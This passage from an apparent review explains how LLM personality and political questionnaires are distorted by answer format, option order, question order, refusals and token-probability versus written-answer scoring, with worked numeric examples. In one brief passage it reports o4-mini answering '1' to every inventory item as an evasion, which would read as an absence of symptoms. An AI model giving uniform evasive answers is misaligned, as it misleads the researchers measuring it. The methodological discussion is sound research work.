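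Some of the difference between base and post-trained models may come from the answer format. Base models can't hold a conversation, so the researchers restricted their output to the numbers on the scale, while most post-trained models answered in their usual chat format.

The 41 assistants include several successive versions from the same developers.

| Older and newer model | Gated scale | Permitted scale |
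|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 0.45 → 0.31 | 0.62 → 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.86 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.76 |
| Kimi K2 → Kimi K2.6 | 0.40 → 0.13 | 0.77 → 0.55 |

In three of the five pairs, the newer model makes far fewer gated claims, and in the other two the score is nearly unchanged. Many of these claims resemble items from neuroticism scales, so tighter gating could contribute to the decline in neuroticism that Cadei and Internò observed. Scores on the permitted scale do not change in a consistent direction. Models within a generation can differ even more than models in different generations. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 0.09 on the gated scale and 0.48 on the permitted scale, both far from GPT-5.4's scores.

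Plisiecki and colleagues leave open whether gating changes how a model behaves or only how it describes itself. They regard their inventory as a way to audit a model's self-presentation and say that it can't show whether a model has experiences.

### When the desirable answer is true

If post-training makes a model both act considerately and describe itself as considerate, its answers are socially desirable but also true. Treating them as bias would be the mistake McCrae and Costa warned about, because subtracting d would remove part of the real trait.

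Comparing questionnaire scores with behavior might show how much of a score change comes from disposition and how much from socially desirable answering, which a questionnaire alone can't separate. For example, a model's agreeableness score might rise from 3.2 to 4.2 after post-training. If independent raters who read its conversations also rate it a full point higher, the whole change is due to disposition. If their ratings rise by only 0.4, the other 0.6 points come from socially desirable answering or some other influence on the answers. In practice, the raters' scale would first have to match the questionnaire's, which is difficult to arrange.

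Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 3.64 on agreeableness with one item per prompt and 4.41 with twenty. A stable disposition can't match both scores, but the lower one isn't necessarily right. If GPT-4 is very considerate and answers 3 to isolated statements out of caution, 4.41 may be more accurate. Presenting items one at a time prevents this increase but may introduce a different error.

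Some items can't be checked against behavior. Researchers can compare "I tend to be lazy" with how thoroughly a model does its work, but they can't observe whether little things make it happy. When scores on items of the second kind rise in a new generation of models, researchers can report that the self-descriptions have changed, but they can't tell whether the new ones are more accurate.

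## Order of options, labels and direction of the scale

The layout of a questionnaire can change a model's answers even when the wording of the items stays the same. Four layout effects are easy to confuse. A position preference is a tendency to choose the option in a particular position, such as the first, whatever that option is. A label preference is a tendency to choose a particular letter or number, such as "A" or "1". Direction sensitivity means the answer depends on whether the scale runs from disagreement to agreement or the reverse. A question-order effect is the influence of earlier questions and answers on later answers.

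On an ordinary rating scale, "strongly disagree" is both the first option and number 1, so a tendency to pick the first option produces the same answers as a tendency to pick number 1. Researchers can separate the two by changing the order of the options and their numbering independently. The table shows how three hypothetical models would answer on a five-point scale. One always picks the first option, and another always picks number 1. The third agrees with the item and answers 4, the usual number for "agree", even when the numbering has changed.

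| Layout | Always takes the first line | Always takes number 1 | Always answers 4 for "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strongly disagree" first, numbered 1 | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Agree |
| "Strongly agree" first, numbered 5 | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Agree |
| "Strongly disagree" first, numbered 5 | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Disagree |
| "Strongly agree" first, numbered 1 | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Disagree |

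Each model has its own pattern over the four layouts. A researcher who compares only the top and bottom rows will notice that the layout matters but can't tell whether position or number causes the effect.

### Letters and positions in early models

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the classic attempt to separate the effects of option labels from those of position. It used exam questions to test 20 models, including several Llama versions and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Moving every correct answer to option A raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41%.

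To find out why models favor some options, Zheng and colleagues calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. A model with no preference should do about equally well on all four groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation of the four accuracies was 5.5 percentage points. They then scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C and each letter could appear in any position. The standard deviation hardly changed (5.1), so the unevenness was tied to the letters rather than their positions. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

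They conclude that label preference is the main cause and that position preference is weaker and less regular. Removing the letters didn't test position alone, because it also changed how the models gave their answers. Some models still clearly favored certain positions without letters. In the larger Llama 2 models, the unevenness rose slightly on two of the three tests, perhaps because the two preferences had partly cancelled each other out when the letters were present. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, favored different letters, so researchers can't assume that a new version has its predecessor's preferences.

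In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, such as whether a person has health insurance. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the letter A. The researchers then presented each question with its answers in many orders, so that every answer appeared equally, or almost equally, often under each letter and in each position, and averaged the results.

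After this adjustment, the base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options, regardless of the question or the model's size. The answers of post-trained models varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even spread than to the answers of the American population. Even GPT-4, whose answers were the most similar to people's, was closer to the census data than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. An even spread is a reasonable reply to the census questions, which ask about "this person" without describing anyone, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same on opinion surveys.

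On a five-point scale, evenly spread answers average 3 for every trait. A midpoint score from a balanced test may therefore mean that the model answers inconsistently rather than moderately.

In another experiment on base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the letters and positions of the answer options independently. Letter preference was more common than position preference and declined less with model size. They suspected that "A" was popular because it often begins English sentences. When they relabeled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models preferred "I". Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced letter preference but made position preference much stronger, so neutral labels alone do not remove the bias.

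Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested old models and relied on the first token of the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that post-trained models are more robust when researchers read the written answers instead.

### A habit that looks like a trait

A model's preference for one option has little effect on its exam score when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid option D, yet their ordinary scores were very close to their average scores across all four positions of the correct answer. On a questionnaire, such a preference can bias the score because the first option usually means the same thing on every item.

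Suppose a model takes the first option regardless of content in a share p of cases and otherwise gives answers that average D. If the first option is worth F points, its score is

score = (1 − p)D + pF

Suppose two model generations have the same content-based average, D = 4, on a scale with only forward-keyed items. The older model picks the first option regardless of content in 20% of cases, and the newer one does so in 5%.

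| Layout | Older model | Newer model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strongly disagree" (1) first | 3.40 | 3.85 | +0.45 |
| "Strongly agree" (5) first | 4.20 | 4.05 | −0.15 |
| Average of both | 3.80 | 3.95 | +0.15 |

The newer model seems to have gained 0.45 points with the usual layout and lost 0.15 with the reversed one, although its disposition hasn't changed. Averaging the two results removes the directional error, but a difference of 0.15 remains because the habitual answers now average 3 and pull both models' scores toward the midpoint. The pull is stronger for the older model, which has more of these answers. Balanced keying has the same limitation, since a habitual 1 becomes a 5 on reverse-keyed items and the habitual answers again average 3.

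A model's scores on the two layouts can be used to correct for the pull. The gap between the two scores is 4p, so the older model's gap of 0.8 gives p = 0.2. Removing the habitual answers from its average score of 3.8 gives (3.8 − 0.2 × 3) / 0.8 = 4, and the same calculation gives 4 for the newer model. The correction works only if the habit is equally strong in both directions and on all items. It also misses a preference for the middle line, which stays in the middle when the list is reversed.

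### Direction and format in newer models

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the effect of scale direction on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. In one version, 1 stood for "very important" and 4 for "not at all important"; the other reversed this. The study also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of the option.

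All five models changed their answers significantly. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Reversing the meanings changed both which option came first and what the number 1 stood for, as in the top and bottom rows of the layout table, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

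The direction of a position preference also varies. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a test by Rupprecht and colleagues in which almost all of 18 models favored the last option. In the example above, this preference would reverse the error, and the newer model would appear to have lost 0.15 points with the usual layout.

The number of options can matter as much as their order. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries, it chose the neutral midpoint of a five-point scale every time. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its answers appeared to rank some nationalities above others.

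*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions, rating scales with 2 to 10 points in both directions, and open questions. In one item, a boy is afraid of failing math because it is too hard, while a girl finds the class too easy. Asked who is bad at math, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list of options but answered "The boy" when the question was open. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at math.

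Across 360 such items and 158 survey questions, the format substantially changed the results and sometimes reversed rankings. The three models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may be more consistent. Still, if a new model's ratings differ from an old model's multiple-choice answers, researchers shouldn't attribute the difference to the models.

### Earlier questions

Question order affects people too. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When people were asked about each politician first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When they were asked about each second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

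Kang ran a similar test on a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with 18 pairs of questions. The first question and its answer stayed in the conversation when the model received the second. In 14 pairs, moving at least one of the two questions from first to second changed the probability of a given answer by more than 17 percentage points. In the other four pairs, the changes were below 3 points.

The effects were often large because the model gave most answers a probability near 1, so a change of order could flip an answer outright. The effects also depended on the labels. For one pair, the two changes in probability added up to 1.56 (out of a possible 2) with one assignment of the letters A and B, and to 0.05 when Kang swapped the letters.

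Kang's main interest was a regularity in human surveys called the QQ equality. People's answers to each question may shift with the order, but the share who answer the two questions differently stays about the same whichever comes first, at 22.1% and 22.5% in the Gallup poll. Swapping the letters changed whether the model appeared to follow this rule in 4 of 13 question pairs. A single small model can't show how common such effects are, but the result illustrates why a test of question order also has to balance the labels.

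*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of question order in personality testing. The study, called PERSIST, tested 25 open models on the BFI-44 and the SD-3 in 250 random orders. It also used 100 paraphrases of each item, and collected more than 2 million responses in total. The main experiments ran at temperature 0 and kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

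These standard deviations describe answers to single items, but a trait score averages several. If the answers to nine items vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.3 / √9 = 0.1. But when the items share a conversation, many answers can shift in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between items, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.22, and that of the difference between two models, each tested in one order, would be 0.32. One order per model is then not enough to establish a change of 0.3 points. Averaging over 250 orders would make this error negligible.

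Shuffling the questions mattered only when the conversation history was present, so sending each item in a separate request removes question-order effects. Compared with separate requests, including the history also made answers steadier in the four models with more than 50 billion parameters and much less steady in the 19 smaller ones. A large new model may thus look more stable than a small old one partly because it handles a long conversation differently. Tosato and colleagues add that larger models give more extreme answers, which leaves less room for variation near the ends of the scale.

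Reasoning before answering generally made the answers more variable, although the researchers had expected it to help. Paraphrasing added to the variation from shuffling, but only in the larger models.

### Stable ranks and shifting scores

Some researchers accept that absolute scores depend on the format and rely on the ranking of models instead. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, September 2026) provides the best evidence for this approach. The benchmark has 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and measures how often a model chooses the more secular one or the more "emancipative" one, which favors autonomy and equality over obedience. The scenarios cover seven themes and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging another person's behavior. Twenty models took the test, eleven of them also in Russian and at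 a second temperature.

To compare the rankings under m conditions, they used Kendall's W. Ignoring ties, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where n is the number of models and S measures how far the models' rank totals lie from their average (the sum of squared differences). W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m when they are random. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 for emancipative values and 0.51 for secular ones, compared with 0.25 for chance. It also exceeded chance for theme, language and temperature.

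Absolute scores were much less stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score ran from 0.573 when models acted as agents to 0.797 when they judged others, a range of 0.224. Across themes, the range was 0.207. Each role and theme had its own scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of this variation.

A stable ranking of twenty models does not show that one family has changed. Ranks were most stable at the extremes, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second on both measures in every role. Models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on secular values. Two successive versions of a model may have similar scores, so their order can easily change. Ranks also don't measure how large a difference is.

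The gap between two versions may also depend on the role. DeepSeek v3.2 varied by 0.071 across roles on emancipative values, while GigaChat 2 Max varied by 0.461. If two generations differ this much in their sensitivity to the role, we could measure a large change in values under one role and none under another, and subtracting the average effect of the role would not correct this.

A ranking can even be stable because of a bias. Didenko and colleagues varied role, theme, language and temperature but always presented the options in the same order. Among the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically, the secular or emancipative choice was the second option in 91.5%. Suppose two generations would both make that choice 60% of the time based on content, but the older one takes the second option regardless in 5% of cases and the newer one in 20%. If the 91.5% holds for all the scenarios,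 they score

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.915 = 0.62 and 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.915 = 0.66

The newer model would tend to rank higher under every condition, even though its values haven't changed. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to repeat the test with both orders. Their pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the records don't include the pilot's size or the models it covered.

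### The cost of counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means presenting every item in all relevant orders and averaging the results. Full counterbalancing of n options requires n! orders, which is 2 for two options, 24 for four and 120 for five. Cyclic counterbalancing requires only n orders. It moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until every option has been in every position once. The table shows the number of requests for one run of the BFI-44 when each item is sent separately.

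| Design | Layouts per item | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 1 | 44 |
| Both directions | 2 | 88 |
| List order and numbering reversed independently | 4 | 176 |
| Cyclic order of the five options | 5 | 220 |
| All orders of the five options | 120 | 5,280 |

Cyclic counterbalancing suits lists of unrelated options. On a rating scale it produces odd sequences, such as "neutral, agree, strongly agree, strongly disagree, disagree", which may confuse a model. Presenting the scale in both directions keeps its sequence intact but doesn't balance a preference for the middle line. For most questionnaires, the four-layout design seems a reasonable compromise, because it also separates position from number. If the list contains "prefer not to answer", researchers have to decide where to put it, since its position may affect how often a model abstains. Researchers can't fully counterbalance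 question order, because 44 items have more than 10⁵⁴ orders, so they use a random sample of orders or ask each question in a separate request.

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a method that needs fewer requests. It rotates the options for a small share of the questions, uses them to estimate the model's label and position preferences, and corrects the remaining answers. With four options and 5% of the questions, this takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 requests per question instead of 4. They designed it for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but 5% of the BFI-44 is only two items. It also needs the option probabilities, or many sampled answers to estimate them.

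Counterbalancing can replace repetitions without adding requests. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0, and the typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of its runs. Swapping the two options in half of the runs would have shown how much each model's score depended on the order of the options.

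## Refusals and other non-answers

Sometimes researchers can't score a model's reply to an item. The model may refuse outright, say that as an AI it has no views, or discuss both sides of a question without choosing one. It may also choose an option in a form that the scoring program can't read.

Outright refusals can be a small share of non-answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test without telling them they had to pick one of its four options. They examined 100 replies that didn't pick one. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, in 63 it argued for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. Only 6 were refusals. The 22 one-sided replies may have shown a leaning that the scoring didn't count.

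In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues distinguish "objective" replies, such as saying that an AI can't attend parties, from "neutral" ones, such as saying that old and new friends are equally important. When they gave six models 21 questionnaires with no additional prompting, an average of 70% of the replies were usable, ranging from 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for Gemini 2.0.

A count of refusals can overlook most of the missing data. *Framing the Narrative* put questions from national election surveys to ten models, often after a short description of the user. When given these descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused only 5.4% of the questions at the first attempt, but 41% still had no usable rating after up to five more attempts. Most of the unusable replies were overviews of the issue that never gave a rating, and raising the length limit made no difference.

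Other non-answers look like valid answers. A model can choose the midpoint to avoid taking a position, as GPT-4o may have done when Khan and colleagues asked it to compare the value of lives in different countries. It can also give every item the same number. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 psychological inventories in Russian and asked them to explain their answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base preferences and was not allowed to lie, so it had settled on "always '1'". This explanation may not describe how the model reached its answers. If it does, the score reflects an evasion, and on a scale of depressive symptoms, giving the lowest answer to every item would look like an absence of symptoms.

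### Which answers go missing

Leaving out non-answers can push a score up or down, because models refuse most on sensitive subjects. If non-answers fell on items at random, leaving them out would only make the score noisier. Which subjects count as sensitive also differs between models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion at the first attempt and 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine, while Llama 3.1 8B refused most often on Gaza (59%).

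Refusal rates also varied with the user's described ideology. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions from users described as conservative, 16.2% from those described as liberal and 11.9% from those described as neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of questions from the conservative users and 3.1% from the liberal ones.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found that the information in a prompt can affect whether a model answers. They repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In a study about oil drilling and immigration, six models had significantly different rates of missing answers in the control condition than in the other conditions. A researcher who compares only the remaining answers may then be comparing different mixes of conditions.

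### How refusals move a score

Suppose a model answers twenty items that all measure the same trait. After rescoring, ten answers are worth 4 and ten are worth 2, so its score is 3.0. The next generation has the same leanings but refuses six of the items that used to score 2. The remaining fourteen answers add up to 48.

| Treatment of the six refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 48 / 14 | 3.43 |
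| Count each as 3 | (48 + 18) / 20 | 3.30 |
| Assume the lowest answer, 1 | (48 + 6) / 20 | 2.70 |
| Assume the highest answer, 5 | (48 + 30) / 20 | 3.90 |

Leaving out the refusals makes the model appear to have gained 0.43 points. Counting them as 3 reduces the error to 0.3 but doesn't remove it, because the model's real leaning on these items is 2. The last two rows are worst-case bounds, and the true score of 3.0 has to lie between them. If a share r of the answers is missing and the others average M, the bounds on a five-point scale are

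(1 − r)M + r and (1 − r)M + 5r

The bounds are 4r points apart. For the extraversion scale in the study by Shao and colleagues, where 24.9% of the answers were missing, they are about one point apart. Researchers can narrow this range by making assumptions about the missing answers. If the model in the example never gives extreme answers, the missing ones lie between 2 and 4, and the bounds become 3.0 and 3.6.

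Researchers can also compare the two generations only on the items both answered. Here both score 3.43 on the fourteen shared items, which correctly shows no change. But this comparison can't detect a change on the refused items. If the new model's leaning on those six had moved from 2 to 4, its true score would be 3.6, but both models would still score 3.43 on the shared items.

*Framing the Narrative* uses both methods to measure the gap between a model's answers to liberal users and its answers to conservative users, scored on a five-point scale. The matched comparison includes only combinations of question and user profile that the model answered for both ideologies.

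| Model | Gap, all usable answers | Gap, matched | Combinations kept | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.468 | 0.460 | 74.9% | −0.199 to 1.108 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.121 | 1.084 | 85.6% | 0.769 to 1.427 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.615 | 0.579 | 78.9% | −0.045 to 1.146 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.679 | 0.679 | 99.8% | 0.676 to 0.682 |

For Claude Haiku 5.5, the missing answers could in principle cancel the gap or nearly double it. These extremes are unlikely, since they require every missing answer to lie at the end of the scale that distorts the gap most. Counting the missing answers as neutral gives a gap of 0.551. Among answers the model gave only after first failing to respond, the gap is 0.472, which suggests that the questions it tends not to answer differ somewhat from the rest.

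The two Llama models belong to successive generations, and the gap more than doubles from one to the next. Their worst-case ranges overlap, however, so the data don't strictly rule out an equal gap in both. (The models also differ greatly in size, so even a certain difference would not show what a new generation changed.)

### Retries, prompts and exclusions

Many researchers repeat a question until the model answers. This recovers data but can hide a change in the refusal rate. If a model refuses an item with probability q and attempts are independent, it refuses n times in a row with probability qⁿ. Suppose one model generation refuses 20% of the time and the next 60%. After ten attempts, the expected share of missing answers is close to zero for the first and 0.6% for the second, so both data sets look complete. Reporting the refusal rate at the first attempt, as *Framing the Narrative*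 does, avoids this problem.

Fedorinina and colleagues reduced missing answers in advance by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the fewest refusals and the most valid answers. They chose it without looking at the scores, so they could not have picked it for the profile it produced. The prompt could still affect the profile, because it may get answers from a model that would otherwise have declined.

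Fedorinina and colleagues neither filled in nor removed the answers that were still missing, but examined the causes. GPT-OSS-20B had 17 missing cases, in which it refused or asked for more information about the user. DeepSeek-R1 had 53, but it had usually attempted the questionnaire, so they attribute these to errors in formatting or parsing. A better parser might therefore recover DeepSeek-R1's answers but not GPT-OSS-20B's. The distinction isn't always clear, since elsewhere the paper describes DeepSeek-R1 as having refused the attachment questionnaire.

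Pate and colleagues excluded a model from an analysis when more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. For opinions on the policies, this rule removed Claude 3 Haiku from two of the four studies and Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four, so no study could compare the two generations. Pate and colleagues describe the missing answers as models "opting out", but some may be unfinished responses. Reasoning models often failed to respond in preliminary tests with a 1,000-token limit, and doubling the limit may not have been enough for every question.

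### Forcing an answer

Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test used prompts meant to make the model choose an option. Without such a prompt, four of their ten models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the statements. They argue that if a model wouldn't normally take a side, the side it takes when forced to choose is poor evidence of its values.

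In one study, four prompts demanded an answer with increasing force. Mistral 7B v0.1 always answered, while the two GPT-4 versions almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to answer but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences for the user.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the format changed the answers by asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write short opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so agreement bias in the multiple-choice format could explain much of the difference. Both formats demanded a stance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcing one.

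*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) defends political tests against this criticism. Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 tests, ten times each, with randomly chosen wording around the questions. On average, 11% of replies were invalid, rising to 33% for GPT-4. He repeated each unanswered item up to ten times. If the model still gave no valid answer, he left the item blank or, where the test required an answer, chose one at random. Most tests placed most models left of center, and the scores varied little between repetitions. Rozado argues that results this consistent are not random. He considers the objection to forced choices "more valid" and recommends studying open-ended answers too.

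His strongest evidence on forcing comes from a repeat run without the closing request to choose an option, at a lower temperature and with a higher token limit. Invalid replies rose to 20%, but the chatbots' scores hardly changed, so the leftward lean is unlikely to come from that request alone. However, the models still had to choose among fixed options, and consistent results could also come from a consistent bias.

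Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. In the tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 stayed on the economic left across ten wordings of the question, but its position varied from −1.5 to −3.2. That 1.7-point difference is about the same as the standard deviation between Rozado's 24 models on the same axis (1.74). The test can support the claim that a model leans left, but a single wording can't show that a new version leans further left than the old one. Averaging over many wordings, as Rozado did, makes that comparison more reliable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* keeps the forced format, partly because of Rozado's results, but limits its conclusions to positions on this test.

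Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to the answer options also forces an answer, without any special prompt, even if the model would have written a refusal.

### Refusal as a result of its own

Consistently declining to take sides on abortion is itself a disposition, and it matters to users because they would get a different reply from a model that gives its opinion. If a new generation refuses more often, this can be a real change even if its political leanings are the same, but it should not be counted as a change in those leanings.

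Hyojung Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested versions of Qwen3.8-27B on questions about social groups in which the text didn't contain the answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". Before safety training, the model picked a person or group in 1,620 of 8,139 questions, and 1,397 of these answers (86%) matched a stereotype. After safety training, it picked a person or group in 575 questions, and 535 of these answers (93%) matched a stereotype.

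Judged by the answered questions alone, safety training made the model more prejudiced. But 517 of the 535 stereotyped answers had been stereotyped before, and only 11 were new answers to questions on which the model had previously abstained. The share rose mainly because the model had stopped answering many of the other questions. Han separates the two effects with an identity. If A is the share of questions answered and L the share of answers that match a stereotype, the overall rate of stereotyped answers is S = A × L, and its change is

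ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL

where 0 marks the earlier version and 1 the later one. With these counts, S fell by 10.6 percentage points. Answering less often contributed −11.1 points and the change in L contributed +0.5. Han warns against reading the second term as a change in the model's preferences, because L describes a different set of questions in each version.

A refusal rate needs the same checks as any other score. When Han put the "unknown" option in each of the three positions, the safety-trained model abstained on 92.6% of questions when the option came first and on about 95% when it came second or third. On 7.8% of the questions, whether the model answered depended only on the option's position. Han had set a target in advance of at least 93% abstention, and the model met it under two of ten random arrangements of the options.

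The share of unreadable replies also varied, from 1.8% for the safety-trained model to 7.2% and 9.3% when Han repeated the training with different random seeds. Of the first model's 148 unreadable replies, 42 named an option that the parser had failed to detect. A rise in non-answers between generations may therefore reflect the layout or the parser, and researchers should read a sample of the replies before calling it a change in disposition.

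In the twenty-item example, an accurate report would say that the new generation refuses 30% of the items, up from none, and that its answers to the other fourteen haven't changed. It would draw no conclusion about whether the model's leaning has changed on the six items it refuses.

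## Scoring token probabilities or sampled text

Scoring the options' token probabilities would have given a number even for the six items the model refused to answer in the twenty-item example. Ye and colleagues find that researchers use both this method and scoring written answers. Each method has several versions, which differ in what counts as the answer.

### What counts as the answer

Suppose a model gives options 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.25, and its successor gives them 0.05, 0.02, 0.03, 0.80 and 0.10. The simplest procedure takes the most probable option as the answer, which is 4 for both models, so the score doesn't change.

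The expected score treats the whole distribution as the answer. If pₖ is the probability of option k,

expected score = Σ k pₖ / Σ pₖ

Dividing by the sum renormalizes the probabilities, which is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't options. The older model scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 1.40 + 1.25 = 3.20 and the newer one scores 3.88, a gain of 0.68, compared with no gain under the first procedure.

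The two procedures can also disagree the other way round. Suppose options 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44 in one generation and 0.44 and 0.46 in the next, with the remaining probability split evenly between 2 and 5. The most probable answer rises by a full point, but the expected score rises by only 0.02.

A researcher can also estimate the expected score by sampling many written answers at temperature 1 and averaging them. For the two models above, the average of 30 answers to one item has standard errors of 0.29 and 0.15, respectively. Averaging over ten such items reduces these to 0.09 and 0.05. At a lower temperature, the model picks the most probable options more often, so the average no longer estimates the expected score.

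When an option takes more than one token, its score has to come from the probability of the full answer text. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, worked this out for models that pick random numbers:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × … × P(stopping there)

Without the last factor, the probability of "agree" would include every reply that continues as "agree strongly". Ansari also adds up the probabilities of different spellings of an answer, because "4" with and without a space before it are usually different tokens. Leaving out a spelling produces a plausible but wrong result and no error message.

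Ansari calls the total probability of all valid answers the valid mass. In one test of a small Qwen3 model, the valid mass was 0.15, and 14% of 5,000 sampled replies were valid, which confirms the calculation. Renormalizing over the valid answers would have hidden the 85% of the probability that went to invalid replies.

Longer texts have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Song and colleagues favor the probability of whole responses over self-ratings because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of itself. Their texts were replies to everyday queries rather than rating options. They summed the tokens' log-probabilities without correcting for length, then repeated the analysis with a correction. Some correlations changed, but the main result held.

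Finally, the researcher can let the model reply freely, then record how a person or a second model classifies the reply. This is the only one of these procedures that can record a refusal as a refusal, but it adds the classifier's errors.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Many early studies scored only the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this shortcut on 414 opinion survey questions with six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. It compared the option whose letter had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

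Refusals explained part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer up to 51.4% of the questions. "Refused" was one of the options, so first-token scoring could register a refusal if the model picked that option's letter, but not if it declined in its own words. The second version of Mistral 7B refused more often than the first, and first-token scoring would largely miss this difference.

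Much of the mismatch between first-token and written answers was unrelated to refusals. When the prompt included a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as the answer about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

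*Look at the Text* extended the comparison to exam questions, where the mismatch between first-token and written answers ranged from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. One reason for the gap is that Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its choice came in the third token. Scoring the third token helped a little, but the written answers were still more stable when the researchers reordered the options or added typos. Mistral, which usually started with the letter as instructed, was about equally stable under both methods.

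Scoring sampled text requires a good classifier. In *My Answer is C*, simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of replies, while a model trained on about 1,000 labeled replies reached 99%.

The models in these two studies are old, but the errors don't depend on the models' age. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that first-token scoring can misread a reply even when the first token is a valid option. For example, it counts "A possible answer could be C" as A. Researchers can reduce this problem by prefilling the start of the reply with text such as "My answer is" and scoring the next token.

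Reading only the first token can also misrecord numbers with several digits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that rated texts from 0 to 100 but wrote its ratings one digit at a time, so this method would have recorded an 85 as an 8. On a 1-to-10 questionnaire scale, the same error would record a 10 as a 1.

### Comparisons on survey questions

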